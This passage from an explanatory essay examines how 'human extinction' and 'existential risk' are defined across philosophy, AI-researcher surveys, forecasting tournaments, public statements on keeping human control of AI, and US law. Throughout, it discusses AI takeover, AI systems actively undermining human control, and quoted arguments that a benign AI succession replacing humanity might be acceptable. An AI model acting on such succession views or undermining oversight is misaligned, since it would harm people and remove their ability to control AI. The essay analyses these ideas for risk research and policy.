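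Torres attributes this view to a group of overlapping movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism (which tries to do the most good with limited resources) and longtermism (which gives great weight to the far future). Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru named the group TESCREAL, after the initials of the seven movements. Torres concedes that not everyone who signed the statement belongs to one of them.

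In 2025, *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* made the charge more harshly. In it, Torres accuses people who favour replacing our species of using "two linguistic tricks" to present themselves as opponents of human extinction. The first is to define "humanity" so that it includes whatever comes after us. The second is to appear to talk about extinction in general while caring only about final extinction. The two tricks largely overlap, because if our successors are human by definition, human extinction cannot occur while they exist, and there is no need to distinguish terminal from final extinction.

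Suppose someone warns that a badly designed AI might kill us all and make paperclips. This would be extinction in the narrow sense. It would also be extinction in the broad sense if that sense requires successors to be conscious or have moral status, and it would be an existential catastrophe even on Bostrom's definition. A listener who takes "extinction" in the narrow sense therefore learns something true about the danger. But she wants people to go on living, and she may not realize that the speaker might be just as content for a well-designed AI to replace them.

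Torres notes that two people can both say "human extinction should be avoided" and that their agreement "may be merely superficial". This matters if they try to act together, because one of them might be working to create the posthuman species that the other dreads. If the second person donated to the first's cause after hearing his warning about human extinction, she would have some reason to feel cheated.

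Several of the people Torres quotes as advocates of replacement may be wrong, but they hardly seem to be using a definition to deceive anyone. They bluntly use the narrow sense of "humanity". Shiller wrote of engineering "the extinction of the human race". The roboticist Hans Moravec "cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century". Torres also quotes Yudkowsky, who said that if "sacrificing all of humanity" were the only reliable way to get godlike superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun, he would ultimately make that trade. None of these remarks would make sense if humanity included its replacements.

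Effective altruists don't always use the broad sense either. The EA Forum's reference entry *Human extinction*, last edited in June 2022, defines the term as "the destruction of all members of the species Homo sapiens". It then calls human extinction one of Ord's three main types of existential catastrophe. This is not quite right if conscious, moral machines might take our place, though the mistake looks careless rather than deliberate.

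Bostrom and Ord also state their definitions openly, and Finneron-Burns describes Bostrom as one of the few who define "humanity". Torres had earlier been more tolerant of different definitions. In a 2023 essay that Finneron-Burns quotes, Torres wrote that "humanity" and "extinction" have many "equally legitimate" definitions.

But a legitimate definition can still mislead people who don't know about it. Ord explains his use of "humanity" a few pages into a discussion that most newspaper readers will never see. It seems fair to expect speakers who use a common word in an uncommon sense to say so. These replies therefore leave only the part of Torres's charge that concerns how the public understands the word, and that part doesn't require anyone to have lied.

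### Does the broad sense treat our end as a success?

Torres also objects that, in the broad sense, "no tragedy will have occurred" if the right successors replace us, and our disappearance might even be "a cause for rejoicing". The usual reply is that the definition is neutral about the events it excludes. If conscious machines took over after killing us, the event might not count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, but it wouldn't follow that the event was good.

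This reply works for extinction, but not as well for lost potential. Torres quotes Ord's warning that "forever preserving humanity as it is now may also squander our legacy", and that reaching our full potential would probably mean "being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today". Bostrom likewise thinks that permanently ruling out such changes might be an existential catastrophe. So their definitions allow for a posthuman future and, combined with their views about what is valuable, can also count a refusal to change as a catastrophe, which matters to anyone who wants human beings to stay roughly as they are.

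Even so, transforming humanity is different from killing people. Ord and Bostrom write about what we might become, and Torres accepts that unmodified humans could live alongside posthumans. A person could think it tragic to forbid all enhancement and equally tragic for anyone to die to make room for it.

According to Torres, the "consensus view" is that human extinction would be bad at least insofar as it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will. Torres finds only rare exceptions, such as the Gaia Liberation Front, which has urged radicals to exterminate humanity with engineered diseases. Even among people who want humanity to die out, most reject killing and would rather everyone chose not to have children.

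The longtermists whom Torres criticises share this view. Torres quotes Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage, who wrote in 2013 that billions of painful deaths would be "one very bad thing" about human extinction. They thought the loss of all future generations was far worse, but they were clearly not indifferent to the deaths. The phrase "no tragedy" in the 2023 article therefore seems too strong for a case in which an AI kills everyone. In the 2025 paper, Torres is more careful and allows that we might still call the event a horrible catastrophe.

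The paper distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which people die out, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of what happens during the process. On these views, nothing bad has happened if everyone freely decides not to have children and nobody suffers. Further-loss views add that an empty future is bad in itself, perhaps because it contains no happiness or because nobody is left to finish our scientific and moral projects.

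Torres leans towards an equivalence view but has some sympathy for the idea that losing humanity would be a further evil. On a strict equivalence view, how bad a takeover would be doesn't depend on whether we define "humanity" narrowly or broadly. The murder of eight billion people is equally terrible whether or not we call it extinction, and a handover in which people willingly stopped having children would not be bad just because it ended our species. The definition matters more to people with further-loss views, who must decide whether the machines' future makes up for the absence of ours. An equivalence theorist can still object to misleading language, because people can't freely agree to a handover if they don't know that anyone is proposing one.

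### Studying extinction separately

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, then at existential risk research centres in Oxford and Cambridge, argue that researchers should separate the study of human extinction from a particular vision of the future, which they call the "techno-utopian approach". They trace this vision to transhumanism, strong longtermism, and total utilitarianism, which seeks the largest possible sum of well-being.

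Cremer and Kemp point out that the original definition of existential risk "is not concerned with humans per se". They think the future of Earth-originating intelligent life is a different subject from human extinction and doubt that it obviously belongs under the same name. They also expect many people to object to putting a billion years of sustainable, fair human life without major technological progress in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone.

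Cremer and Kemp argue that few people share the moral outlook behind these verdicts. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the view that only the consequences of an action make it right or wrong, and total utilitarians are a smaller group within that 23.6%. When the World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2007, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unpopular view may still be correct, but they worry that a small group with unusual values could decide for everyone else which risks are worth taking.

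Newer definitions use more abstract terms, such as "potential" or "expected value", and could in principle suit people with many different values. In *Response to Phil Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, Haydn Belfield accepts many of the criticisms of Bostrom but argues that newer work, most prominently Ord's, doesn't face the same problems. Cremer and Kemp are less impressed by the change. They give Bostrom some credit for transparency, because readers can see his transhumanist values and reject them. An abstract definition may contain the same values without anyone noticing, even the person who uses it.

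They find an example in Ord's proposal that humanity should first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection", an extended discussion of what its potential is. They ask how we can tell which events threaten our potential, or when we are safe, if we don't yet know what that potential is. They accept the partial answer that people can agree to prevent some disasters before they agree about utopia. Almost nobody wants a nuclear winter, and an asteroid strike would rule out nearly every future that anyone hopes for. But this agreement is mostly about extinction and similar disasters, and it is much weaker when the choice is between two futures that both have supporters.

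Cremer and Kemp therefore propose dividing the field into four areas. In extinction ethics, researchers would ask how good or bad human extinction would be. In existential ethics, they would compare different kinds of society and future, and decide what would count as an existential risk. In the other two areas, they would study the causes and likelihood of global catastrophes and of human extinction. These two areas are better suited to scientific methods, and researchers could work on them without first settling the ethics.

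An example shows the benefit. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills every human this century, and that in a fifth of those cases a flourishing, conscious civilisation follows. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that people survive under a permanent dystopia. The risk of human extinction from AI is 10%. The existential risk, on Bostrom's definition, is 13%, which combines the 8% chance of extinction without such a successor and the 5% chance of dystopia. Someone who reports either figure under the other's name will mislead people about both risks. Cremer and Kemp complain that journalists do this when they present Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction.

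Researchers can also blur the distinction between existential risk and extinction risk. ÓhÉigeartaigh, for example, says that the two terms may be interchangeable in his review. This is harmless for asteroids but less safe for AI, which might end the species without ending everything that Bostrom means by humanity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is more explicit. It calls the disappearance of a species and the destruction of humanity's potential "different claims", and classifies human extinction as existential only on the assumption that it would also destroy humanity's prospects. Readers who expect humanity to have worthy successors can then see that this is the assumption they reject.

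Separating the subjects doesn't remove every difficult case. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of technical research on preventing AI from causing human extinction, suggests that people may find it easier to agree on which events count as human extinction than on what would benefit humanity. But it also asks whether humanity would be extinct if no biological humans remained but emulations of human minds were still running. A researcher could stipulate that it would be, and then estimate probabilities. She would be choosing what to measure, and could still think that the emulations' world was not a catastrophe.

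The separation also leaves open whether the end of *Homo sapiens* would be bad. Shiller and Finneron-Burns could use the same estimate of extinction risk, even though he might welcome some of the outcomes it covers and she would welcome none. Cremer and Kemp have another reason to focus on our own species, which is that its members already exist and researchers can ask them what kind of future they want.

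## Which meaning do surveys, public statements and laws use?

Most surveys, public statements and laws about existential risk are about humans. They differ mainly in whether they count only human extinction or also a permanent loss of human power. Two prominent statements from November 2026 are about keeping control of AI.

### What AI researchers answered

The best-known figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. In October 2023, they asked 1,321 of these researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

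Two smaller groups answered variants of the question. The median answer was 10% among the 661 people asked about an outcome caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI systems, and 5% among the 655 people asked about only the next hundred years. Failing to control AI is only one way AI advances could lead to such an outcome, so its probability can't be higher than the probability for AI advances overall. Each person answered only one version, so no individual was inconsistent, but the wording may well have affected the answers.

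All three versions name the human species. A respondent who took the question literally would have to count the replacement of everyone by conscious, flourishing machines as extinction. The second half of the question also covers futures where people survive. Because it uses the word "similarly", respondents have to decide whether a future in which humanity is comfortable but powerless would be as severe as extinction.

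Nearly all the researchers also answered a question about how good or bad the long-run effects of very capable AI would be for humanity, dividing 100% among the possible outcomes. The question gave human extinction as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome. The mean for extremely bad outcomes was 9%, well below the means of 14.4% to 19.4% for extinction or disempowerment. The more likely explanation for the gap is that people give smaller numbers when they have to divide 100% among several outcomes. But some respondents may have expected an extinction or disempowerment that wasn't extremely bad, as Shiller might.

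These answers are three years old, and only 15% of the invited researchers took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* said in October 2025 that a 2024 round had taken place, with results "coming soon". Scientific American's opinion article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the survey framed the question.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered similar questions. Their mean estimate before the event was 50.5%, much higher than the AI researchers' estimates. Most of that gap is probably due to who chose to attend.

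In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit for leaders in the field estimated the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Their median estimate was 25%, and most of this group too already took the risk seriously. Some explained how they had understood the question. One did not count a future as disempowerment if carefully considered human preferences still had a major influence on it, "even if humans as they exist today aren't around". Another excluded futures in which humans deliberately hand power to a successor species that keeps many of our values.

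Both respondents added a condition that was not in the question. Under the question's literal wording, a world without humans counts as human extinction, whatever happens to their preferences. A third respondent put extinction below 10% and considered permanent disempowerment a significant possibility, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. So even when a question asks about humans, some people answer the question they think matters instead.

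### Forecasts that count people

The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament left forecasters less room for interpretation because it defined extinction as a human population below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For extinction from any cause, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives medians of 6% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters.

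A threshold of 5,000 is easier to apply than any of the philosophers' definitions, but it doesn't quite match them. Suppose a virus leaves 4,000 people alive on an island, and their numbers grow by 1% a year. In a thousand years there would be more than 80 million. Under the tournament's definition this would have counted as extinction, although the species never died out and its potential might be intact. Shiller's idea of keeping a few thousand humans in small communities might or might not count as extinction, depending on the exact number.

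Participants in the tournament also estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The AI experts' median estimate for AI causing such a catastrophe by 2100 was 12%, four times their figure for extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of experts. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's answers from May and June 2026 to a similar question. If AI progress is slow until 2030, the median expert puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe on this scale at 2% by 2100. If AI can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figure is 10%.

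These numbers are more recent, but they are not estimates of existential risk on any of the definitions. They cover a pandemic that killed one person in eight, even if everyone else recovered within a generation, but they cover permanent powerlessness only if many people died. A willing handover, in which people stop having children and leave the world to AI, could be hard to classify. Nobody would die early, but once the last people were all over ninety, more than a tenth of them would die in any five years, and forecasters would have to decide whether those deaths from old age count as a catastrophe.

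### One future, different answers

In benign AI succession, AI systems take over and create a flourishing civilisation. Whether this counts as an existential catastrophe depends on the wording of the definition. One version in the table ends with no humans, while in the other people live comfortably but never regain any influence.

| Has it happened? | AIs flourish, and the last humans die of old age | AIs flourish, and humans live well without power |
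|---|---|---|
| Human extinction, or disempowerment as permanent and severe (AI researchers, 2023) | Yes | Depends on what counts as equally severe |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans left (tournament, 2022) | Yes | No |
| A catastrophe that kills over 10% of people in five years (expert panel, 2026) | Probably not, though old age complicates it | No |
| Existential catastrophe as Bostrom defines it | No, if AI counts as life | No |

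Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 2% chance that AI kills everyone and achieves nothing of value, a 3% chance of the first benign future, and a 5% chance of the second. She would answer 2% for existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense and 5% to the tournament's extinction question. She might answer 10% to the AI researchers' question. If the three figures were reported separately, they would look like the forecasts of three people who disagree about the risk.

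People who give the same number can also disagree completely. One person's 5% might consist entirely of worthless takeovers, and another's of peaceful handovers that she would welcome. Only the first person has a strong reason to support spending money to reduce the 5%.

Differences in who counts as a survivor explain only part of the variation between surveys. Grace and colleagues mention a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI varied by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked. Giving people examples of other unlikely events made their estimates much lower. Changing who counts as a survivor could not plausibly have an effect that large.

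A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a forum post about a later survey, doubted that wording explained why people at a conference in about 2008 had given lower estimates. The conference question covered only human extinction by 2100 from superintelligent AI, while the later survey covered existential risk more broadly. This could explain the difference only if people at the conference thought such extinctions made up less than a quarter of all existential risk from AI, which the commenter thought unlikely given what researchers focused on at the time.

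### How "existential" comes to mean "extinction"

Some researchers start with Bostrom's definition but discuss something narrower. ÓhÉigeartaigh treats existential risk and extinction risk as interchangeable, and acknowledges that this leaves out collapse and dystopia. He also quotes Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life", but his title refers to the extinction of the human species, and he doesn't comment on this second change.

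The slang term "p(doom)", for "probability of doom", has a similar problem. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) introduces a list of experts' estimates as probabilities of human extinction from losing control of superintelligent AI, but a footnote to the list defines p(doom) as the probability of "existentially catastrophic outcomes". The list includes an estimate of 50% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. A reader can't tell from this whether he meant the chance that everyone dies or the chance of any outcome that ruins the future.

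To convert an estimate of human extinction into one of existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, a reader would have to subtract the probability that benign successors replace humans and add the probability that humans survive in a permanent dystopia. Few people publish these numbers.

### Dying out and losing control

The 2023 statement by AI researchers and executives that Torres criticised does not specify whose extinction the signatories meant. Its single sentence, given in full in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war.

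The organisers wanted a short statement. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports that their preamble said people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement might open up discussion. A clause about intelligent life from Earth would hardly have helped. The statement doesn't specify whose extinction it means, but readers have naturally taken it to mean that of humans. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), for example, describes the experts' warning as one about "human extinction".

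In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads an AI safety team at Anthropic, explicitly referred to the end of humans. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports. The outcome he described would still be human extinction if the AI went on to build a wonderful civilisation.

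The following day, Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in support. But Christiano had spoken of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Extinction would end human control of the future, but people could also lose control permanently and go on living. Someone who expects a loss of control may well expect deaths to follow.

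The public seems to distinguish between AI destroying humanity and humans losing control of AI. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults in October 2025 and found that 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, while 63% thought the same of AI becoming too advanced for humans to control. At least a tenth of respondents must therefore have considered losing control at least somewhat likely, but not destruction.

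People can also lose control of AI systems that aren't hostile. A House of Lords Library briefing, drawing on an international report on AI safety, distinguishes passive loss of control, where people stop overseeing AI systems properly, from active loss of control, where the systems themselves undermine human control. Passive loss of control resembles gradual disempowerment and could go on for a long time without causing any deaths.

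Campaigners often mention both human extinction and the loss of human control. In October 2025, a group of scientists, faith leaders, politicians and artists called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* lists disempowerment and the erosion of human control among the group's concerns, and human extinction as a further possibility. The demand mentions neither danger. The signatories want the ban to stay until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project.

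This demand requires consent, a condition that none of the main definitions of existential catastrophe includes. Building an AI civilisation without public support would breach the ban, even if that civilisation were as happy as Bostrom or Greaves might wish. A commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that no state has an interest in a technology that would strip every state of its sovereignty, a loss that philosophers rarely discuss.

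### "Humans must always retain control"

On 30 November 2026, the British government and the leaders of OpenAI both made human control of AI their central demand. The UK Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), announced that Andy Burnham wanted countries to agree on the core principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The first of four proposed guardrails is that AI does what we want, and that we can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others concern openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good.

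Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar commitment. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would give up on superintelligence altogether if building it meant surrendering "humanity's control over its own future". They propose limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.

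Burnham says "humans", which ordinarily means only our species. Altman and Brockman say "humanity", which in Ord's sense would include an AI that was a moral agent we had created. Their commitment would then allow such an AI to be in charge, because humanity would still control its own future. They almost certainly didn't mean this. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they describe their aim as "human empowerment", and limits on AI relative to people would make little sense if the AI counted as one of the people.

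On that natural reading, both proposals rule out more than the extinction statement did. They exclude a future in which humans live comfortably under the rule of kind and conscious machines. They also exclude the willing handover, even if every person on Earth agreed to it, because humans would still be giving up control forever. Someone who accepts Bostrom's definition might not consider either future an existential catastrophe but could still support the proposals, perhaps because we cannot reliably tell in advance whether the machines would be kind or conscious.

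The demand for control is weaker in other ways. Humans who kept complete control of their AI systems could still start a nuclear war, or use the systems to run a dictatorship that never ended. A rule that humans must stay in control would not by itself exclude such a dictatorship, because its rulers would be human. Of the 59 people surveyed before the 2026 summit, 43 wanted more resources for preventing humans from using AI to take over. Burnham partly addresses this risk by saying that "elected governments serving the public" must shape the future of AI. Altman and Brockman also want to preserve individual freedom.

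### The definition in American law

United States law defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Pielke quotes this definition in *Global Existential Risks* from the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. It is close to the plain sense that Greaves considered and abandoned, and it doesn't mention lost potential.

The Act has a separate term, global catastrophic risk, for events that could seriously harm human civilisation or set it back. Bostrom's farmers, whose descendants never rebuild industry after a nuclear war, have suffered an existential catastrophe by his definition, but under the Act the risk of that outcome is a global catastrophic risk. The difference may matter little in practice. PolicyRisk's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management* explains that the law requires the Department of Homeland Security and the federal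 emergency agency to assess both kinds of risk. The provisions were still in the US Code in May 2026.

An earlier version of the bill in the U.S. Congress also grouped catastrophic and existential threats together, describing them as ones that might cause "significant harm or destruction of human civilization at the global scale" or might end in human extinction. *Senate Report 117-254* likewise describes the bill's purpose in terms of dangers to human civilisation. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), at the research organisation RAND, begin the first assessment under the Act by saying that both kinds of risk could "threaten human civilization". Anyone who reads only that opening might not realise that the law reserves "existential" for extinction.

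Congress's definitions of existential and global catastrophic risk don't fit AI succession well. If machines replaced every human, the outcome would meet the definition of existential risk, whether the machines flourished or only calculated digits of pi. The definition would not cover an outcome in which people survived but lost control of their future. Officials could still call that a global catastrophic risk, but if the society was rich and peaceful, they would have to argue that the loss of control was itself a serious harm. The definitions work much better for asteroids and pandemics, which Congress listed alongside threats from emerging technologies, because asteroids and pandemics leave no successors.

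### Why officials might prefer to name humans

Officials seldom explain why they refer to humans instead of intelligent life or lost value, so we partly have to guess their reasons. One is probably that human extinction is a clear test. A civil servant can ask whether an event might kill everyone without first deciding what makes a future desirable or whether a machine can feel. If the law used Greaves's definition, a department would have to estimate the expected value of humanity, and critics could challenge every assumption behind the estimate.

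Governments also answer to human voters and taxpayers, most of whom presumably expect their government to keep them alive, not to ask whether something better might replace them. A minister who said that an AI takeover might be acceptable if the new civilisation were happy enough would probably soon lose office. This gives governments a reason to protect humans, but it doesn't show that only humans' future matters. If conscious AIs could one day vote, officials might find the same wording hard to defend.

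The focus on control may also be more practical, because engineers can test today whether they can monitor an AI system or shut it down, while nobody can learn from human extinction after it happens. Altman and Brockman want the first limit on AI capabilities to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. A regulator could at least try to check that, but nobody could measure whether the long-term potential of Earth-originating intelligent life was intact.

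Under a definition based on extinction, however, an agency could report that existential risk had fallen while the chance of a permanent dystopia was rising. Suppose a worldwide surveillance system cut the chance of human extinction from 3% to 1% but raised the chance of permanent tyranny from 1% to 10%. Existential risk would fall by two-thirds in the legal sense but rise from 4% to 11% in Bostrom's sense, assuming that none of the extinctions would have left worthy successors.
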